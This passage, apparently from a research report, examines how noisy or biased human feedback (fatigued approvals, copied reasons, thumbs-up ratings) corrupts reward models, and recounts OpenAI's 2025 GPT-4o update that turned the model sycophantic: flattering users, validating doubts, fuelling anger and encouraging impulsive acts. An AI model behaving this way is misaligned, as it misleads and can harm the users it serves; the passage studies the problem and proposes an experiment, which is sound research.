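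Published methods build similar corrections into training, and each needs its own assumptions:

- *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) derives a training objective that recovers the correct reward model from noisy comparisons. It relies on a model of the noise, and the developer has to set a parameter to suit the data.
- *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) allows one kind of error to be more common than its opposite. It proves that in reward modelling, such lopsided noise is equivalent to the balanced kind, which certain training objectives tolerate. The proof concerns comparisons between two replies, so it doesn't obviously extend to an approval of a single action.
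- *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) estimates how each piece of feedback affected the reward model's performance, which can expose biased labellers. The developer needs a trustworthy measure of performance to start with.
- *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) retrains reward models on examples that break the link between a superficial feature, such as length, and a good rating. This reduced the models' average miscalibration by 6.9%. The developer has to know which features to target.

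All of these are easier to apply when errors don't depend on the case being labeled. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling* offers a method for errors that do, but describes the general problem as open. Approvals are a severe example of this problem because the labels are mostly right for harmless actions and mostly wrong for dangerous ones.

### Copied text in training data

Copied text is easier to correct than false approvals, because software can find the copies. Cohen, Elhadad and Elhadad (2013), in *Redundancy in electronic health record corpora*, studied how the copying common in medical notes affects text mining, the automatic search for patterns in text. In 8,557 notes about 1,247 patients with kidney disease at a New York hospital, two notes about the same patient overlapped by 29% on average, compared with 2.9% for notes about different patients.

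One of their programs looked for words that appear together more often than chance would predict, such as the two words of a medical term. It found 15,814 pairs in the full set of notes, but 36% of these came from the notes of three patients or fewer. When the researchers kept only the latest note for each patient, that share fell to 1%. Many of the false discoveries came from a single note that clinicians had copied repeatedly. For example, five copies of a note signed by a nurse practitioner were enough for the program to count her surname and job title as a meaningful phrase.

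A second program, which sorted words into topics, did no better with the full set than with one note per patient, although the full set was about seven times as large. The best results came from an intermediate set of 3,970 notes, left after software removed notes that were too similar to others. Removing them also cut the share of word pairs that came from three patients or fewer to about 6%.

These programs were much simpler than a modern language model, so the percentages don't carry over, but the problem of counting one observation many times does. If the recruiter pastes "matches the job description" into 112 approvals, a model trained on them could learn to connect that phrase with approval, whatever the action. A developer could remove the repeated reasons as Cohen and colleagues removed similar notes, but 112 clicks on "allow" contain no text to compare. Removing copies also doesn't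 correct an entry that was false when it was first written.

### The sycophantic update of 2025

User ratings can help make a deployed model worse even when reviewer fatigue plays no part. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. The update made the model markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

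OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made its model more sycophantic. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the ratings probably added to the sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the ratings.

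OpenAI doesn't name fatigue as a cause, and the ratings may have accurately recorded what users liked, but what they liked wasn't always good for them. Training can therefore push a model in a harmful direction even when every record is accurate. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how this can happen. If 55% of labellers' choices (an invented figure) favour a reply that agrees with a user's false belief over one that corrects it, a reward model that fits those choices gives agreement the higher score. Training a language model on those scores can then make it agree more often than it did before.

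Most of OpenAI's standard test results looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' reactions. User approval had been part of both the model's training and its evaluation.

### The study that nobody has done

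No published study seems to have followed the effects of a reviewer's workload all the way from the accuracy of her approvals, through the training of a model on them, to the behaviour of a deployed agent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* comes closest. It sets out an argument for how raters' condition could affect a model's replies and a framework for auditing it. Anthropic's experiment measured approvals but did not train an agent on them. Cursor and OpenAI changed deployed models based on users' reactions, but neither reported how tired or busy those users were.

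Researchers could directly test how inaccurate approvals affect a model by randomly assigning reviewers to answer either 20 or 120 approval prompts, with the same dangerous commands planted in both sets. They would train two copies of an agent, one on each group's answers, using the same number of answers for each. They would then count how often each copy attempted something dangerous in a closed test environment. To separate the effect of inattention from the effect of random errors, they could train a third copy on the first group's answers, with errors added at random to match the number in the second group's.
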